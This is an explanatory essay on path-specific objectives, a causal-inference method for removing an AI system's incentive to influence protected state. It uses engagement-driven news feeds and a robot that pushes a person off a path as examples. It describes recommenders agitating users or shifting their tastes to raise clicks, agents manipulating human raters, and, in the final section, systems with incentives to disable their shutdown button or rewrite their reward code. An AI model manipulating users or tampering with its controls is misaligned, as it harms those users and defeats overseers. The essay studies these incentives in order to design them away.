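# Path-specific counterfactuals: training AI systems not to act through protected parts of a person's state

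## Causal graphs, incentives and effects along chosen paths

A path-specific counterfactual describes what an action would have achieved if it had worked through some causal routes and not others. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to establish what causes what, developed the idea for questions about medical treatment and discrimination in hiring. AI safety researchers took it up because a system that learns to raise a score will use any route that works, including routes through the beliefs, moods and wishes of the people it deals with. If the designers can calculate what an action would have scored without the route through the person, they can reward the system for that amount alone, so that it gains nothing by influencing the person.

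### A feed that agitates its readers

A news feed might use software that learns from clicks. Outraged articles agitate some readers, and agitated readers click more. Software that maximises clicks will come to favour outraged articles, partly because of their effect on readers' moods, even if nobody at the company intends this.

Evidence supports several parts of this story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed randomised trials at the website Upworthy, with about 105,000 versions of news stories and 5.7 million clicks. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806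 users with the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and left readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier. For political posts, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. Users liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, but they valued the ranked political posts less than the recent political posts.

The evidence that mood affects clicks is weaker. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, re-ordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X. Moving hostile political posts down the feed lowered readers' anger by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and moving such posts up raised it by about as much. Sadness changed in the same direction. Yet time on the site, reshares and likes showed no significant change, and the researchers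 expect any effect on them to be small. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one increased their engagement and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. But the feed may have affected engagement and opinions independently, so we have to separate the causal paths to find out how much of the extra clicking runs through the reader's state of mind.

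A platform could use a better reward, such as clicks minus a penalty for anger. Platforms rank by engagement partly because it is easy to measure, as Ziv Epstein, who led a study of 715 X users, explains in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). The study found that posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to be amplified than posts in line with them. But when Milli and colleagues simulated ranking by what users say they want, the feed became less angry and less hostile, with almost all of the drop in hostility coming from posts hostile to the reader's own political side.

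A flat penalty on anger is also hard to justify in principle, because an article about a real injustice may rightly anger its readers. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that there may be no defensible ranking of people's preferences or political views, that building one into a machine may be unethical even if it exists, and that designers may not be able to describe it well enough to be trusted with the job. Rewarding the right state of mind would also give the system an incentive to produce it. They call a part of the environment "delicate" when it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their approach keeps the reward for clicks but removes the incentive to influence the delicate part.

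### Models, interventions and nested counterfactuals

Removing a motive first requires an exact account of what causes what. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines as having four parts: a set of variables, a noise term for each variable, a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise. The noise terms are independent of one another, and no chain of causes leads back to its starting point. The noise is the only source of chance in the model, so the values of the noise terms determine the values of all the variables. In the model's graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs to it from each of its direct causes, called its parents.

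In an invented example, a feed shows a reader one of two articles about the same event, one calm and one outraged. The article affects the reader's mood, and both the article and the reader's mood affect whether the reader clicks.

| Article | Chance that the reader becomes agitated | Click rate if not agitated | Click rate if agitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Outraged | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

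The outraged article attracts agitated readers and puts off the rest. Averaged over moods, the calm article gets 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34 clicks per showing and the outraged one gets 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.48, so a system that maximises clicks picks the outraged one.

These rates become a structural causal model if each reader has two independent hidden numbers from 1 to 10, with all values equally likely. The mood number determines whether the reader becomes agitated. The calm article agitates readers whose mood number is 1 or 2, and the outraged article agitates those whose number is 7 or less. The click number determines in the same way whether the reader clicks. A reader who is not agitated clicks on the calm article if their click number is 3 or less, and an agitated reader clicks on the outraged article if it is 6 or less. The other thresholds follow from the rates in the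 table.

The intervention do(article = outraged) replaces the rule that normally chooses the article with the constant "outraged" and leaves every other function and all the noise unchanged. This differs from observing people who happened to read outraged articles, because a real feed may send such articles to people who were already irritable and would click differently anyway. The intervention cuts the link between the reader's history and the article. A variable's potential response is its value after an intervention. For example, mood(outraged) is the mood a given reader would have after the outraged article, and click(outraged) is whether that reader would click.

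Take a reader with mood number 5 and click number 6. The calm article leaves this reader unagitated and earns no click, because 6 is above 3. The outraged article agitates the reader and earns a click. What would the outraged article have earned if the reader's mood had stayed as the calm article would have left it? The answer is a nested counterfactual, a potential response in which one of the inputs is itself the potential response to a different action:

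click(outraged, mood(calm))

For this reader the inner part, mood(calm), is "not agitated". An unagitated reader clicks on the outraged article only if the click number is 1 or 2, so this one does not click. This reader's whole response to the outraged article therefore came through mood. Another reader has mood number 9 and click number 3. Neither article agitates this person, who clicks on the calm one but not the outraged one.

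Over all readers, the nested quantity averages 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28. The calm article, with the same moods, averages 0.34. The outraged article therefore loses when mood is held at what it would have been after the calm article, although it wins by a wide margin when the system may count clicks gained through agitation. No one can observe the 0.28 directly, because a reader who gets the outraged article also gets the mood that comes with it. The model still defines this value, and under suitable assumptions researchers can estimate such values from data.

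### Incentives on a graph

A causal influence diagram adds to the model so far by marking the feed as something that chooses. It is a causal graph whose nodes are decisions, utilities (what the agent is trained to maximise) and ordinary variables. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides, and no arrows leave a utility. In the diagram for the invented feed, the article is the decision and the click is the utility. Arrows run from article to mood, from mood to click, and directly from article to click. The decision has no function until someone supplies a policy, which is a rule for choosing. With a policy, the diagram's underlying model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions and nested counterfactuals work as before. The notation is in current use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for instance, states its whole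 problem in these diagrams.

A designer often knows the diagram but not the functions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the normal case and explains how to draw a diagram from a coarse, qualitative understanding of the system. The shape of the graph alone can rule out some incentives, so the designer can do this without knowing the functions.

The incentive that matters here is what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. The agent has one on a variable if influencing that variable is a means by which it can change its utility. Formally, let "best" be the decision that an optimal policy makes, and let X be the variable in question. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some other decision d gives

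average of utility(best, X(d)) ≠ average of utility(best, X(best))

where both averages take as given whatever the agent observes. On the left, X behaves as if the agent had chosen d, while everything else responds to the best decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, offer a picture of this. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that reaches the world only through X and one that reaches it in every other way. If the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility, the incentive is there. In the feed, the best decision is outrage, at 0.48. Switch only the copy that acts on mood to "calm", and the average falls to 0.28. The system has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's mood.

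The graphical criterion can be checked without these numbers. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) runs from the decision through X to a utility. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so the two averages are equal. To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues show how to build, for any graph with such a path, a model in which the averages differ.

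A graph admits an incentive if it contains the relevant path, which means only that some model with that graph has the incentive. The graph doesn't show how strong the incentive is. If the path is missing, no model with that graph has the incentive. A graph of X's feed with an arrow from mood to clicks admits an incentive to agitate users, but Piccardi and colleagues' null result on engagement is a reason to think that the incentive may be slight for the posts they moved.

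The criterion also leaves out two kinds of case. The first is a variable that is useful to the agent but that the agent cannot affect. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, Mr Jones is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gain by controlling the weather, since it affects the grass, but no path runs from the sprinkler to the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it. The second is side effects. Suppose that agitated readers of the feed also sleep badly, and that sleep does not affect clicks. The feed then damages people's sleep without any incentive to do so, and a method that removes incentives does not protect them.

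Because the criterion is easy to apply, people have used it well beyond news feeds. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied it to a training method in which an agent learns only from its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful each step will be later. They proved that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from the present step to the end of the task. Under their method, the incentive covers only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The incentive on approval remains a concern because the agent may still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* similarly points out that when a system learns from human ratings, the rater's preferences lie on the path from the system's behaviour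 to the feedback. Giving the rater an AI adviser may make manipulation harder, but it does not remove that path.

The analysis is less reliable when there are several decisions or several agents. One can hold all decisions but one fixed, or treat a whole policy as one large decision, but Everitt and colleagues find drawbacks in both approaches. Their example is a common training arrangement in which one component, the actor, picks actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, but under the single-decision criterion it has no incentive to do so, because its own utility is the critic's score. Like all causal modelling, the analysis also requires somebody to know which arrows belong in the graph.

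### Total, direct and indirect effects

The criterion identifies the path through the reader's mood. Removing that path's effect from the score requires a way to measure the effect. The definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013; first published in 2001). Each compares an action with a default action, which here is the calm article.

The total effect of the outraged article is the difference it makes through all routes combined, 0.48 − 0.34 = +0.14. A randomised experiment measures this total effect.

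Measuring a direct effect requires holding fixed the mediator, the variable between the article and the outcome, which here is the reader's mood. One option is to fix it at the same value for every reader, which gives the controlled direct effect. Among unagitated readers, the outraged article does worse than the calm one by 0.10, and among agitated readers it does better by 0.10. The sign of the controlled direct effect therefore depends on which mood the analyst fixes, so a designer cannot use it to choose between the articles.

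The other option is to hold each person's mediator at the value it would have had under the default. Pearl calls the result the natural direct effect and uses a drug that causes headaches to explain how it differs from the controlled direct effect. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for them only in combination with aspirin. If the aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, the drug has an effect, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. If the aspirin is held at what this patient takes when untreated, which is none, the drug does nothing and the natural direct effect is zero.

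The choice between the two effects depends on the decision being made. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the drug's side effect needs to know whether the drug would still work in a population where people take aspirin for all their usual reasons, which is a question about the natural effect. The manufacturer would switch off the path from drug to headache. As Pearl notes, this differs from setting everyone's headache to zero, because people get headaches for other reasons too. The designer of the feed is in a similar position. One reader in five is agitated even after the calm article, and the designer wants to stop the system from gaining from the agitation it adds, with readers otherwise as they are.

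The natural direct effect of the outraged article is

average of click(outraged, mood(calm)) − average of click(calm) = 0.28 − 0.34 = −0.06

Weighting the two controlled effects by how common each mood is after the calm article gives the same figure: 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × (+0.10) = −0.06. This works because the noise terms are independent and nothing else in the example influences both mood and clicks.

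An indirect effect cannot be had by holding a variable fixed, since no variable sits on the direct arrow from article to click. Pearl turns the comparison round. Keep the article at its default and let the mood change to what the other article would have produced. This is the natural indirect effect:

average of click(calm, mood(outraged)) − average of click(calm) = 0.44 − 0.34 = +0.10

The 0.44 is the click rate of calm articles among readers in the mood that outraged articles produce, calculated as 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.50. The two effects also apply to hiring, where the cause is an applicant's sex and the mediator is the applicant's qualifications. The direct effect is what would change if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is what would change if men had women's qualifications and employers still treated them as men.

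The direct and indirect effects sum to +0.04, which is 0.10 less than the total effect of +0.14. The difference comes from an interaction between article and mood. Agitation adds 0.20 to the click rate of the calm article (from 0.30 to 0.50) but 0.40 to that of the outraged one (from 0.20 to 0.60). The outraged article agitates an additional half of all readers. The natural indirect effect, which keeps the calm article on the screen, includes an increase of 0.20 for each of them, or 0.10 averaged over all readers. The further 0.20 per agitated reader, which adds another 0.10 on average, appears only when article and mood change together. Neither effect includes it, because the direct effect holds mood fixed and the indirect effect holds the article fixed.

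In general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Switching from the outraged article back to the calm one, with mood held as the outraged article leaves it, lowers the click rate from 0.48 to 0.44, a direct effect of −0.04. The indirect effect is 0.10, so the total effect is 0.10 − (−0.04) = 0.14. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

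If the reward uses the direct effect itself, calculated with mood at its default, the outrage article scores −0.06 and the system chooses the calm one. Subtracting the natural indirect effect through mood from the total effect instead gives 0.14 − 0.10 = +0.04, and the system would still choose outrage. That score still includes the interaction, which exists only because the article agitates people.

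### Effects along chosen paths

Direct and indirect effects are enough when there is one mediator. Real systems have many variables, some that the designers want to protect and others that the system may use freely, and the causal paths through them cross. Pearl's path-specific effect covers this general case. It takes a graph, a selection of its arrows, an action and a default action, and is defined as follows.

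1. For each variable, split the parents into those whose arrow to it is among the chosen ones and all the rest.
2. With the noise held the same, work out what values the rest would have had under the default action.
3. Rewrite each variable's function so that the parents on chosen arrows enter with whatever values they now take, while the rest enter with their default values, as constants.
4. Run the rewritten model with the new action and again with the default action. The difference in the outcome is the path-specific effect.

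In the invented feed, if the only chosen arrow is the one from article to click, the function for mood receives "calm", because mood's only parent is the article and the arrow between them is not chosen. The function for the click receives "outraged" along the chosen arrow and the default mood along the other. The result is 0.28 − 0.34 = −0.06, which is again the natural direct effect. If the two arrows that run through mood are chosen instead, the procedure returns the natural indirect effect, +0.10.

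The definition shows its worth on a graph with one more variable. Pearl's own example has this shape, although the labels here are new. The article affects the reader's mood. Article and mood both affect how long the reader stays on the page, and mood and time on the page together determine whether the reader clicks on an advertisement:

- mood = f₁(article, noise₁)
- time = f₂(mood, article, noise₂)
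- click = f₃(mood, time, noise₃)

Suppose the question concerns only the path from article to mood to time to click. Neither mood nor time can stay fixed, since both have to vary for the effect to get through. The procedure keeps f₁ as it is, feeds the default article into f₂ alongside the new mood, and feeds the default mood into f₃ alongside the new time. The effect is then

f₃(default mood, f₂(new mood, default article, noise₂), noise₃) − the click under the default article

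The calculation now uses two values for mood, the new one along the path to time and the default one along the path to the click. This causes no mathematical problem, and a simulator can do it, but no reader is ever in two moods at once. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses the established name for a variable in this position, a recanting witness. When a graph contains one, data cannot determine the size of the effect without stronger assumptions.

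*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that if the graph included every intermediate variable, the direct effect would always be zero, because every cause works through something. "Direct" can therefore only mean "not through this mediator". For the feed, the −0.06 includes every effect of the outraged article that does not pass through agitation as the designers measured it. If the article also makes readers afraid, and fear makes them click, that route counts as direct until somebody adds fear to the graph and protects it as well. The same paper notes that real manipulations rarely match a natural effect. In the feed, one can seldom show readers one article while giving them the mood another would have produced.

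The lack of a matching manipulation matters less for training an AI system than it does in medicine, provided the designers have a model good enough to compute the path-specific effect. Farquhar and colleagues use this effect as the score that an agent maximises, and call it the path-specific objective. In the feed, it would rank the calm article first, by 0.34 to 0.28.

That ranking depends on the default. Suppose the designers had chosen the outraged article as the default, perhaps because the existing feed already shows it to most people. Both articles are then scored with mood held where the outraged article would leave it, with seven readers in ten agitated. The calm article scores 0.44 and the outraged one 0.48, so a system trained on this score would keep choosing the outraged article.

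## A robot, a blocked path and a person: the path-specific objective defined

The news feed makes a single choice about each reader, but many systems act repeatedly, and each action changes the circumstances of the next. Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective for agents that act over many steps, and the paper that introduces it gives the example of a robot fetching an ice-cream cone while a person stands on the short path to it. The robot can go the long way round while the ice cream melts, or it can push the person into the river and then take the short path. The robot gets no reward for the push itself, only for what the push lets it do next.

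### Delicate and robust state

The method first divides the agent's environment into a robust state, which the agent may use as a means to its end, and a delicate state, which it should not. In a video recommender, for example, the designers may know exactly what price to put on the bandwidth that videos use, so bandwidth can go into the robust state. Users' preferences go into the delicate state.

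Farquhar and colleagues have a name for each half of the definition of a delicate state: "subtle" for hard to write a reward for, and "manipulable" for easy to harm by deliberate influence. They list five reasons why a state may be subtle. Two of them, the lack of a defensible ranking and the difficulty of describing one, came up with the news feed. The other three extend the idea beyond people's minds:

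- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. A machine might keep its reward function in memory that it can alter. Any penalty for altering the memory is part of that reward function, so the alteration can delete the penalty.
- The law may forbid the reward. Designers could easily reward a trading system for moving the price of an asset, but deliberately moving a price may be market manipulation.
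- The designers may want a division of labour. Judges apply the law as it stands and leave the political consequences to others. In the same way, one AI system's performance score may be an input to a second system, and the designers may not want the first system to work on the score itself.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function does not solve the problem in any of these cases, just as rewarding only clicks does not solve it for the feed.

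Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security. A program that makes users type out a command before it deletes their code protects them against accidents but not intruders, whereas a secret password protects against both. The path-specific objective suits states that are protected against accidental harm but not against deliberate manipulation.

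It is unclear whether a person's mind is such a state. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. If the algorithmic feed changed people's political opinions merely as a by-product, those opinions are less stable than Farquhar and colleagues suggest.

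One harmful example shows that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable. No manipulable state can be stable under every possible behaviour, because by definition some behaviour harms it. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and designers have to investigate it case by case. Assuming stability is most plausible for parts of a system that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward.

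### The objective over many steps

Farquhar and colleagues model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the present state, the present action and chance. At each step *t* there is a robust state S*t*, a delicate state Z*t*, an action A*t* and a reward R*t*. The agent observes the current states and reward before it acts, and its utility is the sum of the rewards, called the return. The causal graph has these arrows:

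- The present robust state, delicate state and action all affect the next robust state.
- The same three variables affect the next delicate state.
- The reward depends on the action and on both kinds of state before and after it.

An action can affect the delicate state directly, as the push does, or by changing the robust state, which then changes the delicate state at a later step. For example, a recommender might make a good suggestion that brings a user back more often, and the extra visits might gradually change the user's tastes. If designers cut only the direct arrow, the system would still have an incentive to change tastes through the number of visits.

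The method therefore cuts the arrows from each action and each robust state to the next delicate state, at the present step and at every later one. It keeps the arrow from each delicate state to the next, so tastes still develop, and the arrows that lead out of the delicate state, so tastes still affect visits and rewards.

To turn the cut graph into a score, the designers also need a policy for the agent's future actions and a default action, written ā. They need the policy because the value of an action depends on what the agent does later. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy that the agent currently expects to follow. This leaves only one open decision, so the criterion for instrumental control incentives applies. The path-specific objective for an action *a* is its path-specific effect on the return, relative to ā, along the arrows that remain.

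Their Proposition 1 has two parts. The cut graph admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state at any future step. And the path-specific objective has a simple form:

objective(*a*) = return(*a*, Z(ā)) − return(ā)

Here Z(ā) is the entire future course of the delicate state under the default action. The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. In practice, the designers calculate the return as usual but replace the delicate state with the values it would have had under the default.

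Two steps are enough to see why this works. Leave out the noise terms, which stay the same throughout, and let *f* and *g* be the functions that produce the next robust and delicate states. After the cut, the model computes:

- S₁ = *f*(S₀, Z₀, *a*), which responds to the agent's actual action
- Z₁ = *g*(Z₀, S₀, ā), which is the default value Z₁(ā)
- S₂ = *f*(S₁, Z₁(ā), A₁), which combines the new robust state with the default delicate state
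- Z₂ = *g*(Z₁(ā), S₁(ā), A₁(ā)), which is again the default value Z₂(ā)

At every step, the function for the delicate state receives only default inputs, so it returns a default output. Every other function, including the reward function, receives the delicate state's default values. Pearl defines the path-specific effect as the total effect in this modified model, which is the return under *a* minus the return under ā. No chain of arrows in this model leads from the action to a later delicate state, so the graphical criterion rules out the incentive.

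The calculation uses two values of S₁, its new value in the function for S₂ and its default value in the function for Z₂. This makes S₁ a recanting witness, so experiments alone cannot determine the objective over more than one step, although a simulator can compute it.

The designers can estimate the default course of the delicate state in several ways, but the values they fill in must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the values do depend on it, the agent regains an incentive to act through that state. In the extreme case, the designers fill in whatever the agent's behaviour would produce, and the objective becomes that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the designers compute the score, they can protect a state that the agent cannot observe, provided they know its value.

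### Why the agent may still change the delicate state

The designers remove the arrows only from the model they use for scoring. In the real world, the push still puts the person in the river. The claim about incentives holds because an agent's incentives depend on the model in which its policy is optimal, and training has made this policy optimal in the cut model. Nothing the agent does to the real delicate state can raise its score, so it has no reason to act on that state, but it also has no reason to avoid side effects.

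A third article in the invented news feed shows how much this can matter. Suppose it is an eyewitness report of the same event. The report agitates nine in ten readers, and four in ten click on it whatever their mood.

| Article | Readers it agitates | Clicks per showing | Clicks with mood as the calm article leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 in 10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Outraged | 7 in 10 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
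| Eyewitness report | 9 in 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A feed that maximises clicks shows the outraged article and agitates seven readers in ten, while a feed with the path-specific objective shows the eyewitness report and agitates nine. The second feed gains nothing from the agitation, but its readers are worse off. In this example, readers' moods are manipulable but not stable. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the content that best fits a user's present view of the world might also radicalise them. Their simulated recommender, discussed in a later section, also changes its users' tastes without an incentive to do so.

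A designer who wants the delicate state to stay as it is needs an impact measure, which penalises change whatever the reason for it. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrasts impact measures, which are meant to avoid change, with path-specific objectives, which "don't try to change" the state. Unlike a path-specific objective, an impact measure may give an agent a reason to stop people from developing new interests.

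### The barging example

In the ice-cream problem, the delicate state is the person's position, which is either "on the path" or "in the river". The agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Earns 1 and ends the task | Earns 1 and ends the task |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10 and ends the task |
| Push | Puts the person in the river, earns 0 | Nothing happens |

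The person starts on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns a reward of 10. A penalty of 11 for pushing would prevent this, because pushing and taking the short way would then earn −1, while the long way earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues agree that a penalty would work here. They chose an easy case so that they could check the agent's behaviour against a corrected reward, but they intend the method for states where nobody can write a corrected reward.

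For the path-specific agent, the scoring model holds the person's position fixed at whatever it is when the agent makes its decision. While the person is on the path, a push doesn't move them in this model, so the short way is worth nothing. The agent therefore takes the long way and earns an ordinary reward of 1. Its corrected reward is also 1, because it has pushed nobody. Its ordinary reward is much lower than its rival's 10, but this is deliberate, because the ordinary reward leaves out something the designers care about.

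The payoffs include no penalty for delay, so in the scoring model an agent that pushes and then takes the long way also earns 1. Pushing therefore ties with leaving at once under the path-specific score. Even a slight penalty for delay, such as for melting ice cream, would make leaving at once score higher. Without one, an agent that happened to break the tie by pushing would find the person in the river at its next decision, take the short way and earn 10.

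The agent does respond if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. At the next decision, the designers hold the person's position at "in the river", so the short way scores 10 and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases because the agent adapts to the actual situation. If the person were already in the river, a flat ban on the short way would make the agent give up the ice cream with no benefit to the person. But because the agent is indifferent to the person's position, it also gains nothing by stepping carefully to avoid a collision or by pulling the person out. Designers who want either behaviour have to reward it separately.

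To test this response, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. They report these results:

| Agent | What it does | Ordinary return | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long way, or the short way if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

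A hand calculation comes close to the figures in the last row. If the random draw covers all three actions, each unintended action has a 1 in 30 chance. The agent can then expect (28 × 10 + 1)/29 = 9.69 once the person is in the river, and (28 × 1 + 9.69)/29 = 1.30 from the start. If the draw covers only the two actions the agent would not have chosen, each has a 1 in 20 chance, and the agent can expect 1.45 from the start, which is close to the reported 1.43 but does not match it. After the penalty for accidental pushes, the two versions give 0.92 and 0.87, which both round to the reported 0.9.

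By the same arithmetic, an equally clumsy agent that always intended to take the long way, even with the person already in the river, would average only 0.63, or 0.45 after the penalty. The path-specific agent causes exactly as many accidents but scores higher because it is flexible enough to take the shorter way once the person is in the river.

### Does the agent intend to influence the state?

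Farquhar and colleagues describe their agent as one that does not intend to use the delicate state. Intention has no agreed formal definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls defining it an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook described the attempt as "the road to hell". Farquhar and colleagues use the definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that thing.

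The formal test compares the agent's action *a* with a set of alternatives. The agent intends to affect a variable X if, for some alternative *b*,

average of utility(*b*, X(*a*)) ≥ average of utility(*a*)

On the left, X has the value that *a* would give it, while everything else responds to *b*. If *b* is now at least as good as *a*, then *a* was worth choosing because of its effect on X. Sometimes several effects together motivate an action. A man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead may still have enough reason to plant it if one of them is going to die anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore fix the smallest set of variables that makes some alternative as good as the action.

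By this test, the ordinary robot intends to move the person. Its plan earns 10, and if the person were in the river regardless of what it did, it could earn the same 10 by taking the short way without a push. The path-specific robot's score already uses a position that its action cannot change. Fixing the position again changes none of the scores, so the robot cannot be choosing an action because of its effect on the position.

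The intention test resembles the test for an instrumental control incentive, which keeps the best action but lets X respond to an alternative. The intention test instead holds X at the value it takes under the best action and lets everything else respond to an alternative. Everitt and colleagues note that both tests lead to the same condition on the graph. In a particular model, however, they can disagree.

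The original two-article feed, which has an incentive to control mood, is such a model. Suppose that, whichever article readers saw, they would be as agitated as the outraged article makes them. The calm article would get 0.44 clicks, still fewer than the outraged article's 0.48, because agitated readers prefer outrage, so guaranteed agitation would not change the feed's choice. The smallest set that passes the test contains only the click, so on this definition the feed intends to win clicks but does not intend to agitate anyone. A designer who worries about agitation should rely on the incentive test here. Cutting the path removes both the incentive and the intention.

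Both the definition of intention and the path-specific objective depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it can reach five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, whereas if it has only a variable for the death, they intend the death. Similarly, if the robot's designers protected the person's health but left the person's position in the robust state, the objective would still reward the robot for getting the ice cream by moving the person, so the robot would still push. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of variables among the main obstacles to using their method in real settings.

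What a person intends also depends on the alternatives to their action. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is a different job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. The default action has a similar role in the path-specific objective, since it determines which features of the delicate state the designers take as given.

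In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a fault in how the older account extends from intending to affect a variable to intending a particular outcome. It requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible. Suppose a recommender is rewarded for watch time, which is highest when users fall asleep with the app running. On the older account, the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep, although it has no power over their sleep. Ward and colleagues repair this by fixing outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's policy brings them about. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Proposition 1 removes this path, so the result for path-specific agents still holds under the new definition.

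Proposition 1 applies to an agent that is optimal for its objective, but a trained network may have learned to pursue something else. Ward and colleagues test for this by guaranteeing an outcome that the agent's policy brings about and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far end of each level. When earlier researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent carried on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for what the agent did, even though training had rewarded it for that. A network trained on a path-specific score could likewise learn aims that the score never rewarded.

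For this check, testers have to fix the outcome that each robot's own policy produces. For the path-specific robot, that means keeping the person on the path, and its behaviour then stays the same. If testers simply placed the person in the river, both robots would change course. The ordinary one would skip the push, and the path-specific one would no longer take the long way.

The test for intention can also mislead when applied to language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, the model refused. The extra sentence probably made the danger more obvious, but a naive reading of the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The later paper *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) nevertheless applies this definition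 of intention to the design of a system, and treats an outcome as intentional if the system is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome.

These accounts bear on whether a path-specific agent can manipulate people. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* treats manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert. By that definition, an agent that doesn't intend to influence a person's preferences cannot manipulate that person, however much it changes those preferences. The law, however, often holds people responsible for effects they foresee but don't intend.

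Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, illustrates this with a man who bombs his own aircraft for the insurance money. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, he intends to collect the insurance but does not intend to kill the passengers, because their deaths contribute nothing to the payout. An English court can still convict him of murder, on the basis of what lawyers call oblique intent, if death was virtually certain and he knew it. Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either given the action or given that the plan succeeds. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers are sure to die if the plan succeeds.

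The eyewitness report agitates nine in ten readers, and the same proportion of those who click. With any threshold below 0.9, the path-specific feed counts as obliquely intending the agitation. "Virtual certainty" presumably requires a higher probability, but an article that upset nearly every reader would meet it. Because Ashton's definition does not refer to the agent's utility, changing the reward removes oblique intent only if it leads the agent to choose a different article.

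## Shutdown buttons and reward functions: ignoring one channel of influence

The robot's designers wanted to protect a person on a path, but designers may also need to protect their own controls, such as the button that shuts an AI system down or the code that computes its reward. A system that scores more while it is running has an incentive to disable the button, and a system that can access its reward code has an incentive to rewrite it. Researchers proposed several ways to remove these incentives before the path-specific objective existed, and Farquhar and colleagues treat those proposals as special cases of it. The proposals differ in which arrow of the causal graph they cut and what they use as the default.

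### The agent's own policy as the default

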